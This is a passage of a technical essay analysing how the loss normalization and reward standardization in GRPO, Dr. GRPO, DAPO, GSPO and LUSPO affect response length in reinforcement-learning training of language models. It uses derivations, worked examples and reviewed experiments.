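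The balance holds only for the first step. After that, correct responses are shorter than wrong ones, so $\text{Cov}(1/T, R)$ is positive, and a second step of the same size lowers mean length to 248.6 tokens. If the policy continues in very small steps until it answers correctly every time, mean length falls to about 176 tokens. (The ratio of short to long correct responses tends to $x^3 \approx 2.96$, where $x^4 + 4x = 10$.) If only one response in ten is correct at the start, mean length falls to about 118. The few remaining wrong responses approach 400 tokens, so a plot of wrong responses alone would show length rising even as the overall mean fell. When the loss is divided by a constant instead, mean length stays at 250 from either starting point.

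Some sign of this split appears in real training. In the Qwen3-1.7B-Base runs of *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, the sequence mean was one of two methods with a large gap in the predicted direction. However, pooling easy and hard prompts can produce such a gap under any divisor.

### From the split to net growth

If the sequence mean does make whole runs longer, something must upset the cancellation. One candidate is that a network shares its weights between responses. Take the same four outcomes, and let a single weight shift probability from short to long responses at rate $\alpha$ among correct ones and at rate $\beta$ among wrong ones. Correct responses push this weight down in proportion to $\alpha$, and wrong ones push it up in proportion to $\beta$. The resulting change in mean length is proportional to

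$$(\beta - \alpha)(\beta + \alpha) = \beta^2 - \alpha^2.$$

When the loss is divided by response length, responses get longer if wrong answers are easier to lengthen than correct ones. This seems plausible for mathematics, where a model can stop once it has found the answer and keep trying if it hasn't, but it is an assumption about the base model. When the loss is divided by a constant instead, the gradient on the same weight is zero, so comparing the two runs would show optimizer-induced length drift.

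Sharing between prompts could have a similar effect. A prompt that the model never solves provides no gradient, but its responses may still resemble the wrong answers to other prompts and change along with them. Suppose half the prompts behave like the example above and the other half are unsolved, with the same starting lengths. If responses to the unsolved half lengthen from 250 to 263, as the wrong answers do, the average over all prompts rises to about 256, even though average length did not increase for any prompt that provided a gradient.

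Clipping can also upset this balance by removing the gradient from one side. Tokens in short responses receive the largest updates, so their probability ratios reach the clipping limits soonest when a trainer takes several steps on one batch. In the example, mean length would rise if clipping removed the gradient of only the short correct response, and fall by the same amount if it removed only that of the short wrong response. The fall seems likelier for tokens the model is already confident about. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability cannot exceed 1, but its ratio can easily drop below 0.8. For such tokens, clipping therefore limits only the updates from wrong responses, which lower the token's probability.

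Over many steps, training also changes the samples. In the free-control model, this shortens responses from 250 to 176 tokens. In a real run, the model may also discover longer methods that work, in which case both normalizations lengthen its responses.

Two runs can end up with different response lengths even if neither run's responses grow. Suppose one response in ten hits a limit of 4,000 tokens and fails, while the rest have 400 tokens and are correct half the time. Both normalizations shorten responses, but for each percentage point of success gained, mean length falls by 6.5 tokens under a constant and only 1.3 under the sequence mean. The sequence mean weights the failed long responses by 1/4,000, so they hardly affect the covariance. Measuring the change in length per point of success makes this comparison independent of step size. The sequence-mean run would end up with longer responses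 than the other because its divisor weakened the pressure against responses that hit the limit, though a researcher might mistakenly conclude that the divisor had lengthened responses.

### Ascent conditions

An update can change length in an unwelcome way and still raise success. Schwab works out when a length-weighted update fails to do even that. For 0/1 rewards he rewrites the decomposition as

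$$F = c\, \nabla J + J(1-J)\,(C_+ - C_-), \qquad c = (1-J)\,\mathbb{E}[w \mid R{=}1] + J\,\mathbb{E}[w \mid R{=}0],$$

where $C_+$ is the covariance between $w$ and the score among correct responses and $C_-$ the same among wrong ones. If all correct responses have one length and all wrong ones another, both covariances vanish, and dividing by length leaves the direction of the true gradient intact. Harm requires different lengths within a class. The update is certain to raise success, for a small enough step, if the second term is smaller than the first.

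His three-outcome case from an earlier section breaks this condition. The policy is a softmax over three adjustable scores (logits), with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

| Outcome | Plain gradient on logit | Length-weighted update on logit | Resulting rate of change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, length 100 | −0.09 | −0.00189 | +0.00031 |
| Correct, length 1 | +0.01 | +0.00901 | +0.00140 |
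| Correct, length 100 | +0.08 | −0.00712 | −0.00171 |

The length-weighted update lowers the logit of the wrong outcome, but it lowers the logit of the common correct outcome by more. Since a softmax depends only on differences between logits, the wrong outcome gains probability.

The effect needs an extreme difference in length. At these probabilities, success falls only if the long responses are more than 32.7 times as long as the short correct one. Schwab checked a grid of 1,176 policies of this kind. None had a harmful update when the long responses were up to 10 times as long, three did at 20 times, and 156 (13%) did at 100 times. Real models can produce both one-line answers and very long solutions, but the grid doesn't measure how common such cases are in practice.

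The result also depends on how the optimizer turns a gradient into a step. Under the natural gradient with full control over every response, the numbers in the third column are the changes in probability, so the wrong outcome's probability falls by 0.00189 and success rises. Schwab proves that, to first order, no length weighting can make the natural gradient lower success if rewards are fixed at 0 or 1, the baseline is between 0 and 1, and the policy has full control over every response. The guarantee no longer holds once the policy has fewer parameters than outcomes. When he restricts the same three-outcome policy to a single parameter, even the natural-gradient update lowers success. Language models share parameters across all responses, and their trainers generally use adaptive optimizers with momentum, so neither result applies to them directly.

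An update that lowers expected return at first can still lead to a good final model. Schwab simulated a small decision process in which a policy could finish in one step or take branches of 50 to 150 steps, and compared updates with and without length weighting over 32 random seeds after matching their initial size. The expected return started at 0.855. After 512 samples, it had risen by 0.021 without length weighting and fallen by 0.004 with it. After 8,192 samples, it had reached 0.955 without length weighting and 0.971 with it.

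He included two controls useful for experiments on language models. In the first, he divided every update by the current mean length instead of dividing each response by its own length, and the run ended at 0.954, close to the unweighted run. In the second, he gave all branches the same length, and the weighted and unweighted curves matched to within rounding error. The differences in the main experiment therefore came from variation in the weights between responses, not from the overall scale of the loss. The ranking of the two methods still depended on when in the run they were compared, and when averaged over the whole run, it also depended on the learning rate.

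### Unbiased or length-invariant

A weighting may not be able to both follow the true gradient and keep long responses from dominating the update. In *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which dividing by length favours short responses through larger gradients per token, while not dividing favours long ones through larger gradient sums. Their example pairs a correct response of 50 tokens with a wrong one of 500.

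"Favours" is misleading in the second case. Removing the divisor gives the 500-token response more weight in the update, but that response is wrong, so the extra weight pushes its probability down. If the two responses are equally likely, both covariance formulas predict shorter responses. Much of the confusion about length bias comes from assuming that a response with more weight in the update becomes more frequent.

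In July 2026, Ding and colleagues published another preprint, *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*. According to Schwab, it studies whether gradient correctness and length neutrality are compatible across classes of policies, under explicit assumptions about realizability (what a policy in the class can represent). Schwab adds that a biased direction need not lower reward, so such an impossibility result does not imply that length weighting is harmful.

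The following argument uses the free-control model to illustrate the conflict, but it is not the paper's proof. A weighting is unbiased if its expected update is a multiple of the true gradient, and length-invariant if every response has the same total weight $wT$. Two correct responses to the same prompt, one of 100 tokens and one of 400, earn the same reward. The true gradient therefore raises both probabilities by the same factor, so an unbiased weighting must give their tokens equal weight. A length-invariant weighting must give each token of the shorter response four times as much weight, so no function of length can satisfy both conditions.

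Each assumption is necessary. The reward must be a single outcome for the whole response, because a separate reward for each step could distinguish the two solutions. The policy must be able to change the two solutions' probabilities separately. Lengths must differ among responses with equal reward, because otherwise, by Schwab's formula, dividing by length is unbiased in direction. If length invariance were instead defined as training leaving mean length unchanged, even the true gradient would violate it whenever longer responses are more often correct, and few people would want to remove that growth.

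In their earlier paper, Ding and colleagues avoid the conflict by changing the samples. Their method, EqLen, generates two responses in parallel and compares them up to the point where one ends. It then starts a new pair from the unfinished response and repeats the comparison. The compared segments have the same length, so any weight that depends only on length scales them equally. The paper reports a gain of 5.4 percentage points over the strongest baseline on AIME 2025. EqLen also scores an unfinished segment by the best result among its continuations. Because it changes the sampling and the reward as well as the length weighting, comparing it with GRPO cannot isolate the effect of the divisor.

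## Dr. GRPO and the removal of reward standardization

Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by training the same base model twice, once with the original GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under GRPO. But Dr. GRPO removes both the length divisor and the standard deviation in the advantage, so we can't tell from this comparison which removal caused the difference.

### The runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B

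The base model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, from Alibaba, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. It answered questions from the MATH training set, and the program Math-Verify assigned the 0/1 reward. Both runs used the R1 template, a prompt with instructions to put the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. Neither run penalized the model for departing from a reference model. This helps the comparison, because removing the standard deviation would otherwise have changed the balance between the reward and the penalty.

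The paper suggests using the maximum number of tokens the model may generate as the constant divisor in Dr. GRPO. The researchers also evaluated both models during training on five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

Response length rose along with reward in both runs, as it had for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after reward growth had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented length from "growing wildly", and its wrong answers on the benchmarks were substantially shorter, while reasoning performance stayed about the same. Responses still grew under Dr. GRPO, whose loss has neither the length divisor nor the standard deviation, so at least part of the length drift in this setting has another cause. Reward is the obvious candidate.

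The size of the gap is much less certain. The paper plots and describes the curves, but its text gives no lengths, number of seeds or error bars for these runs. Two runs of the same method can differ by chance, and one pair of curves doesn't show by how much. The paper also reports a similar contrast for a Llama model, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but that comparison combines the same two changes.

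The work appeared in March 2025. Liu and colleagues later presented it at an ICML 2025 workshop on AI for mathematics, and they cite it in their code repository, *understand r1 zero*, as a 2025 Conference on Language Modeling paper. A copy of the repository's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, includes an example command for a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The command samples eight responses per question at temperature 1, with a limit of 3,000 tokens, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.000001. The runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B may have used other values.

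The `--critic_type` option in that command selects either `drgrpo` or `grpo`. Repeating the comparison with this option changes both terms together, as the original experiment did.

### Two terms and one explanation

Liu and colleagues describe two biases in GRPO. Dividing by response length causes what they call a response-level length bias. Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards causes a question-level difficulty bias, because it gives more weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. When they interpret the length curves, they mention only the length bias. Leaving out the difficulty bias would be justified if standardization had no effect on length.

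verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* further blurs the distinction between reward standardization and length normalization. It attributes the longer responses to "group-based reward normalization", which would be the standardization step, but then describes the constant divisor as the cure, even though that divisor does not affect the standard deviation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts advantage normalization and length normalization in separate categories.

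Dr. GRPO also changes the size of the loss. For a group of 400-token responses, half of them correct, and a constant divisor of 3,000, each token's weight times its advantage is 15 times smaller under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO. The larger divisor accounts for a factor of 7.5, and not dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 accounts for a factor of 2. The optimizer may undo most of this reduction, but anyone testing the two terms also has to check the effective step size.

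### The weight of a group

Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. With 0/1 rewards, the group mean is $k/G$, so each correct response has a centred reward of $1 - k/G$ and each wrong one has $-k/G$. The absolute values add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} |R_i - \bar R| = k\,\frac{G-k}{G} + (G-k)\,\frac{k}{G} = \frac{2k(G-k)}{G}.$$

The standard deviation of the rewards is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

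and dividing the sum by it leaves $2\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. For a group of 16, the totals are:

| Correct responses | $\sigma$ | Total without standardization | Relative to 8 correct | Total with standardization | Relative to 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.242 | 1.88 | 0.23 | 7.75 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.331 | 3.50 | 0.44 | 10.58 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.433 | 6.00 | 0.75 | 13.86 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 8.00 | 1.00 | 16.00 | 1.00 |
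| 15 | 0.242 | 1.88 | 0.23 | 7.75 | 0.48 |

A group with one correct response counts 0.23 times as much as a balanced group if the trainer only centres the rewards, and 0.48 times as much if it also standardizes them. Standardization thus roughly doubles the relative weight of a prompt that the model almost always fails, but a balanced group still has the largest total weight. Talk of a "difficulty bias" can wrongly suggest that the harder prompt counts for more.

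The last row also matters for response length. A prompt with 15 correct responses gains as much weight as a prompt with one. If the model writes long responses to prompts it almost always fails and short responses to prompts it almost always solves, standardization gives more weight to both groups. Which group matters more depends on how many prompts of each kind are in the training set at that moment.

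The total is a fair measure of a group's influence, at least when the loss does not divide by response length. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the gradient from one group with standardized advantages is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-),$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average score of the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ that of the wrong ones. (The score of a response is the sum of its token gradients, as before.) The proof takes two steps. The standardized advantages are $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ for a correct response and $-k/(G\sigma)$ for a wrong one, so adding up the terms and dividing by $G$ gives a coefficient of $k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$ on both averages. Since $k(G-k)/G^2 = \sigma^2$, the coefficient is $\sigma$. Without standardization it is $\sigma^2$.

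For $\sigma$ between 0 and 0.5, squaring shrinks small values proportionally more than large ones, which explains the entire difference between the table's two columns.

The largest possible boost grows with group size. Relative to a balanced group, standardization multiplies the weight of a group with a single correct response by $G/(2\sqrt{G-1})$. This factor is 1.5 for groups of 8, as in the example command, 2.1 for groups of 16, and 4.0 for groups of 64, as in the original GRPO experiments. An experiment with small groups can therefore understate the effect of standardization in runs with large groups.

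### From groups to prompts

The number of correct responses to a prompt varies from group to group, so the prompt's average weight differs slightly from the values in the table. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, all responses are wrong in 44% of groups of 16, and those groups have no influence. Averaged over all possible groups, this prompt has 0.19 times the weight of a prompt with a 50% success rate if rewards are only centred, and 0.32 times if they are standardized, which is an increase by a factor of 1.7.

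In the limit of very large groups, standardization amounts to changing the objective. Let $p$ be the success rate on a prompt. With centred rewards, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also derives, the expected gradient is $\nabla p$ up to the factor $1 - 1/G$, so training raises the average success rate. With standardization and a large group, as Bay and Yearick explain with credit to earlier work, the gradient becomes

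$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\,\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

A gain of one percentage point is then worth 2.3 times as much on a prompt with a 5% success rate as on one with 50%.

Bay and Yearick used the solve rates of 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a mathematics dataset, to calculate how the gradient would be distributed with and without standardization. In their calculation, standardization raised the share of the gradient belonging to very easy or very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. They also trained a simulated policy on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single adjustable success probability. GRPO raised success on the hardest prompts, whereas Dr. GRPO stalled on them. These results support the claim about weights but leave its consequences for length open, because neither the calculation nor the simulation involved response lengths, and the simulated prompts could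 not influence one another.

### Standardization and response length

Within a single prompt, standardization cannot favour long or short responses. It multiplies every advantage in the group by the same positive number, $1/\sigma$, which depends on how many responses were correct, not on their lengths. With 0/1 rewards, the expected gradient for that prompt changes in size but not direction, whether the loss divides by response length or by a constant.

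In the free-control model of the previous section, where the probabilities for each prompt change independently, standardization makes some prompts improve sooner than others but doesn't change a prompt's mean response length at a given success rate. The length divisor can change that mean, because it can alter the mix of long and short responses among the prompt's correct answers.

Standardization can still change average length over the training set, because training on some prompts lengthens responses and training on others shortens them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group, compared training methods on Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Part I* and observed that models often generated more tokens when trained on harder data. If the rare correct responses to hard questions are also longer than the wrong ones, perhaps because short attempts skip necessary steps, extra weight on those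 questions lengthens responses.

Two prompts are enough to show this. Each has a group of 16 responses:

| Prompt | Correct | Length of correct responses | Length of wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 of 16 | 700 | 500 |
| Medium | 8 of 16 | 450 | 500 |

Treat these samples as the policy's full set of responses and let it adjust each probability freely. On the hard prompt, raising success by 10 percentage points replaces a tenth of the responses with ones that are 200 tokens longer, so mean length rises by 20 tokens. On the medium prompt, the same gain lowers it by 5. The net change depends on how much of the total gain in success comes from the hard prompt, and mean length rises if that share is above 20%. The four possible losses divide the gain as follows:

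| Loss | Share of the gain from the hard prompt | Change in mean length per 10 points of average success |
|---|---|---|
| Length divisor, standardized (GRPO) | 25.1% | +1.28 tokens |
| Length divisor, not standardized | 14.0% | −1.50 tokens |
| Constant, standardized | 32.6% | +3.16 tokens |
| Constant, not standardized (Dr. GRPO) | 19.0% | −0.25 tokens |

GRPO lengthens responses and Dr. GRPO slightly shortens them, which is broadly consistent with the usual account, but here the entire difference comes from reward standardization. The length divisor works against growth because it reduces the influence of the prompt with longer responses. With standardization in place, removing only the divisor would increase the drift from +1.28 to +3.16.

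I chose the numbers to produce this result would be a fair complaint about any such example, and other lengths give other results.

 The example only establishes that a gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO is possible even when the length divisor shortens responses.

In the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs, GRPO's responses kept growing after reward gains had slowed, which fits either explanation. By that stage, a model tends to have fewer prompts left that it answers correctly about half the time, and many of the remaining mixed groups have only one or two correct responses, or only one or two wrong ones. Standardization increases the weight of these groups the most, so its effect on length should also be easiest to see then.

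The longer wrong answers are not clear evidence of the divisor's effect either. If extra weight on hard prompts teaches the model to write more on hard questions, its wrong answers will be longer on average because it will still get most of those questions wrong.

The template may have added to the problem. Liu and colleagues found that the R1 template cut the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 33.1% to 7.9% before any reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a different model, but if the template hurt it similarly, many groups early in training had few correct responses, and standardization had a larger effect than it would have had with a better prompt.

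### The two-by-two design

The remedy is to vary the two terms independently, which takes four runs from the same base model with the same reward, data and sampling settings:

| | Standardization on | Standardization off |
|---|---|---|
| Length divisor on | GRPO, $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{10}$ |
| Length divisor off (constant) | $Y_{01}$ | Dr. GRPO, $Y_{00}$ |

Here $Y$ is mean response length at a chosen training step. Its first index is 1 if the loss divides by response length, and its second is 1 if the trainer standardizes advantages. TRL and verl have a separate setting for each term, so the two missing runs need no new code.

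Each pair of neighbouring cells isolates one change. The difference $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$ is the effect of the length divisor when advantages are standardized, and $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$ is its effect when they are not. Likewise, $Y_{11} - Y_{10}$ is the effect of standardization under the length divisor, and $Y_{01} - Y_{00}$ is its effect under the constant. The published comparison gives only the diagonal, which adds one effect of each kind:

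$$Y_{11} - Y_{00} = (Y_{11} - Y_{01}) + (Y_{01} - Y_{00}).$$

In the two-prompt example, this sum is $-1.9 + 3.4 = 1.5$ tokens. A researcher who saw only the total would get the sign of the divisor's effect wrong.

The interaction measures how far the effect of one term depends on the other:

$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

If $I$ is zero, the divisor has the same effect with and without standardization, so its effect can be described without specifying which case applies. In the example, the divisor lowers the change in length by 1.9 tokens with standardization and by 1.3 without it, so $I = -0.6$. The two terms interact because both reweight prompts. Standardization gives the hard prompt a larger share of the gain, so the divisor removes more of that prompt's influence.

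Three cells are enough to estimate two of these effects but not the interaction. For instance, comparing GRPO, the standardized constant and Dr. GRPO can split the published gap into its two parts, but it can't show whether the split would be the same if one removed standardization first.

Detecting an interaction also takes four times as many seeds as detecting an average effect of the same size. Suppose the lengths of repeated runs in one cell have a standard deviation of $s$, and each cell has $n$ seeds. The average effect of the divisor over both settings of standardization has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. The interaction adds and subtracts four cell means, so its standard error is twice as large, $2s/\sqrt{n}$.

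The cells without a length divisor may need still more seeds. *VL Norm* (2025), which compares how GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO average the loss, reports that the variance of a response's gradient, before any division by length, grows linearly with the response's length. Runs with a constant divisor could therefore become noisier as responses get longer, in which case equal seed counts would not give equal precision.

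Standardization also changes how fast different prompts improve, so two runs at the same step may have different success rates, and a gap in length between them might disappear at equal reward. Comparing the cells at equal steps and at equal reward, separately for prompts that the base model found easy and hard, would help to separate a difference in learning speed from a difference in how the model answers. If standardization works only by shifting weight between prompts, it should mostly affect which prompts change first. If the divisor works as Liu and colleagues propose, the gap between correct and wrong responses to the *same* prompt should change too.

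A fifth run could control for the scale of the loss by centring rewards within each group and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. All prompts in the batch then have the same divisor, so they have the same relative weights as in Dr. GRPO, but the advantages keep roughly their usual size. If response lengths differed between this run and the one without standardization, the cause would be the size of the updates, not the weighting of hard prompts.

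The design also needs prompts the model sometimes solves. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, a base model with a billion parameters, on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. With a prompt that contained no worked examples, the model answered 0.08% of questions correctly, and about 99.4% of groups of eight would have had no correct response. All four cells would then receive almost no gradient and look alike. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which about 80% of groups would contain both correct and incorrect responses.

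### Runs with only one of the changes

No published study appears to report length curves for all four combinations of length divisor and reward standardization. Hou's study comes closest in design. It includes the standard estimator, a version that replaces the length divisor with a constant but keeps standardization, and Dr. GRPO. It lacks only a run that keeps the divisor and removes standardization. Each variant had two seeds, groups of eight responses and 80 training steps.

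Hou reports accuracy but not length for these variants. Dr. GRPO's final accuracy was 52.9% and 54.4% on its two seeds, compared with 52.6% for the standard run on one seed. Average accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 53.7% across the four variants, which include two further changes to the advantage. Two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Hou concludes that normalization made little difference at this scale.

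The setting may be too mild to show whether the divisor affects response length. In the standard run, mean length grew over 200 steps from 107 to 136 tokens on one seed and from 106 to 126 on the other. Growth differed between the seeds by 9 tokens, nearly half of the smaller increase, so an effect of the divisor would have to be large relative to the total drift to be detectable with two seeds. Publishing the length curves of the existing runs would still be useful, because they would split the gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO into its two parts.

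Liu, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of removing only the standard deviation. They sampled eight responses to each of 128 prompts per batch and trained on either easy or hard questions. On easy questions, the model's answers were soon nearly all correct, so the standard deviation of the rewards fell and dividing by it made the updates very large. Removing the division made training more stable and accuracy higher. On hard questions, where rewards stayed more varied, removing it made little difference.

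The standard deviation removed here was computed over the whole batch, so dividing by it changes the size of every update but not the relative weights of the prompts. The result is therefore about effective step size. It isn't evidence about the difficulty bias, because it doesn't show what happens when prompts the model almost always fails gain or lose influence.

Another of their comparisons comes closer. They centred rewards within each group, then divided them by the standard deviation of either the group or the batch. Using the batch's standard deviation gave clearly higher accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. The two versions weight hard and easy prompts differently, which may have contributed to the result, but they credit smaller gradients and less excessive updates. They give accuracy curves for these runs and do not vary the choice of standard deviation together with the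 way the loss is averaged.

The survey lists two other methods without standardization, GPG and AAPO. They can't fill the missing cells, because methods of this kind rely on other techniques for stability, such as data filtering or momentum terms, and so differ from GRPO in more than standardization.

The best evidence on length remains the Countdown experiment in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, where standardization alone lengthened responses. This effect may not carry over to MATH questions, which have a different mix of hard and easy prompts.

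If the divisor's effect in GRPO is as small as *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* suggests, reward standardization could explain much of the gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Until someone publishes the two missing runs, the gap is evidence that the loss affects response length, but not that dividing by length is the cause.

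## Token-level loss in DAPO and length scaling in GSPO

Two other experiments replace the sequence mean with a loss that gives tokens equal weight. Both keep advantage standardization, so they avoid the main confound in Dr. GRPO, and both include length curves. Equal weights limited the growth in response length in *DAPO* but made responses longer in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*.

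### The token-level run in DAPO

*DAPO* trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model on 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer −1. It reports that excessively long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, and argues that training with the sequence mean penalized these patterns too weakly and reinforced good long responses too little.

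The DAPO developers plotted mean response length and entropy with and without the token-level loss. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, and very high values often accompany gibberish. Under the sequence mean, both showed what they call an "unhealthy increase". With the token-level loss, length still increased, but "more healthily". They give no values in the text for either curve and do not define a healthy increase.

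Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 41% to 42% with the change. The developers sampled 32 answers to each of the 30 problems, so one point is about ten more correct answers out of 960. Sampling gives each score a standard error of up to 1.6 points, not counting variation between training runs.

Comparisons from 2026 differ on which weighting gives better scores. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) reports average accuracies of 31.33% with the sequence mean, 31.80% with an undivided sum over tokens and 32.21% with its own token-level design. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), the sequence mean scored 16.54% on Qwen3-1.7B at the lower of two learning rates, compared with 12.24% for token-level averaging. On Qwen3-4B, token-level averaging scored 0.9 points higher than the sequence mean at the lower rate and 2.8 points lower at the higher rate.

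### The overlong penalty

The DAPO developers added their changes one at a time, and the order matters for the length result:

| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Mask responses that hit the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | 38% |
| Penalize overlong responses | 41% |
| Token-level loss | 42% |
| Discard prompts with all answers correct or all wrong | 50% |

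DAPO's reward already included a length penalty when DAPO introduced the token-level loss. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then falls linearly to −1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct response of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1.

Both runs in the 41-to-42 comparison use this penalty, but it may affect them differently. At that stage, the trainer still kept groups in which every answer was wrong, and the penalty can give these groups nonzero advantages that depend only on length.

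Suppose a group has 15 wrong responses of 4,000 tokens and one of 18,432 tokens. The shorter responses each get a reward of −1, and the long one gets −1.5 because of the length penalty. Standardization turns these rewards into advantages of +0.26 and −3.87, and would do the same if the penalty were −0.01 instead of −0.5. The long response has 6% of the group's total weight under the sequence mean and 24% under the token-level loss. By the covariance formulas derived earlier, the token-level loss shortens responses in this group about three times as fast. Some of the length restraint credited to the token-level loss could therefore come from a stronger response to the penalty.

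The paper does not specify the reward for the two runs in the length curves, so it is unclear whether they come from this stage of the experiment. Entropy collapsed in the developers' early GRPO runs, and raising the upper clipping limit prevented this. Because entropy rises in the sequence-mean run, that run probably used the higher limit, but it could have come before or after they added the penalty.

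### The divisor inside GSPO's ratio

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) divides by length in a less visible place. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed it at Alibaba after GRPO runs on large models had collapsed. They argued that a reward for a whole response calls for a probability ratio for the whole response. GSPO therefore replaces the separate token ratios $r_{i,t}$ with their geometric mean,

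$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/T_i} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log r_{i,t}\right),$$

and maximizes the average over the group of

$$\min\big(s_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big).$$

The exponent $1/T_i$ keeps the ratios of short and long responses in the same numerical range. It also creates a divisor, because differentiating $\log s_i$ gives a factor of $1/T_i$. Ignoring clipping, the gradient is

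$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} s_i A_i\, \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}).$$

GSPO uses the sequence-mean weighting. On the first update from a batch, $s_i = 1$ and GSPO's gradient equals GRPO's. The two methods differ only on later updates, when GRPO scales and clips individual tokens and GSPO scales and clips entire responses.

GSPO averages the probability ratio over many tokens, which keeps it close to 1, so the clipping limits must be much narrower than in GRPO. Zheng and colleagues used limits of 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above for GSPO, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. GSPO clipped a share of tokens about a hundred times larger, but the model still improved more for the same amount of computation.

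*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (LUSPO), by researchers at Meituan, modifies GSPO by multiplying each response's loss by $T_i$. This cancels GSPO's length divisor and gives every token a weight of $1/G$, which is constant normalization with $L = 1$. The multiplication comes after clipping, so both methods clip the same responses when given the same samples and policy. They differ in length weighting and in the overall scale of the loss. A 3,000-token response contributes 3,000 times as much to the loss as it does in GSPO.

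LUSPO keeps GSPO's ratio $s_i$, which depends on length in another way, as *ReSPO* (2026) explains. If a response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000 both have an average log ratio of 0.001 per token, their full probability ratios are 1.11 and 2.72, but $s_i$ is 1.001 for both. The correction for outdated samples is therefore much weaker for the long response than its change in probability requires.

### Length curves under GRPO, GSPO and LUSPO

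The Meituan researchers trained three models with batches of 128 prompts and eight responses per prompt. Rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for the required format, minus up to 0.3 for approaching the length limit. They compared GRPO, GSPO and LUSPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images and text, using ViRL39K, a set of mostly scientific questions with charts and diagrams. Responses grew longer under GRPO, became shorter under GSPO and stayed stable in length under LUSPO.

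The table compares GSPO with LUSPO. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks for the first model, AIME 2024 and 2025 for the second, and six visual benchmarks for the third.

| Base model and training data | Length, GSPO | Length, LUSPO | Score, GSPO | Score, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, DAPO-Math-17K | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, DAPO-Math-17K | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0% | 80.0% |
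| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, ViRL39K | shrinks | stable | 43.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, both datasets | grows | longer throughout | 43.6% | 45.9% |

GRPO averaged 44.0% on the visual benchmarks. LUSPO's advantage on these benchmarks does not extend to DynaMath, where it scored 24.6%, below GRPO (26.2%) and GSPO (25.9%). The paper nevertheless lists LUSPO's difference from GSPO on DynaMath as a gain of 0.7 points.

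The overlong penalty is a smaller concern here than in *DAPO*. For the two text models, it begins at 28,672 tokens, far above the average lengths in the table, so it could directly affect only the longest responses. For the visual model, it begins at 3,584 tokens and doesn't reward shortening responses already below that length.

Learning speed is harder to rule out, because LUSPO also earned more accuracy reward at the same training step. The paper attributes this to longer responses, which give the model more room to explore. But the text models would show the same curves if LUSPO's larger loss made them learn faster and learning these problems takes longer responses. This explanation fits the visual model less well. GSPO shortened that model's responses, so if LUSPO had only sped up the same learning, it would have shortened them sooner, but it did not shorten them.

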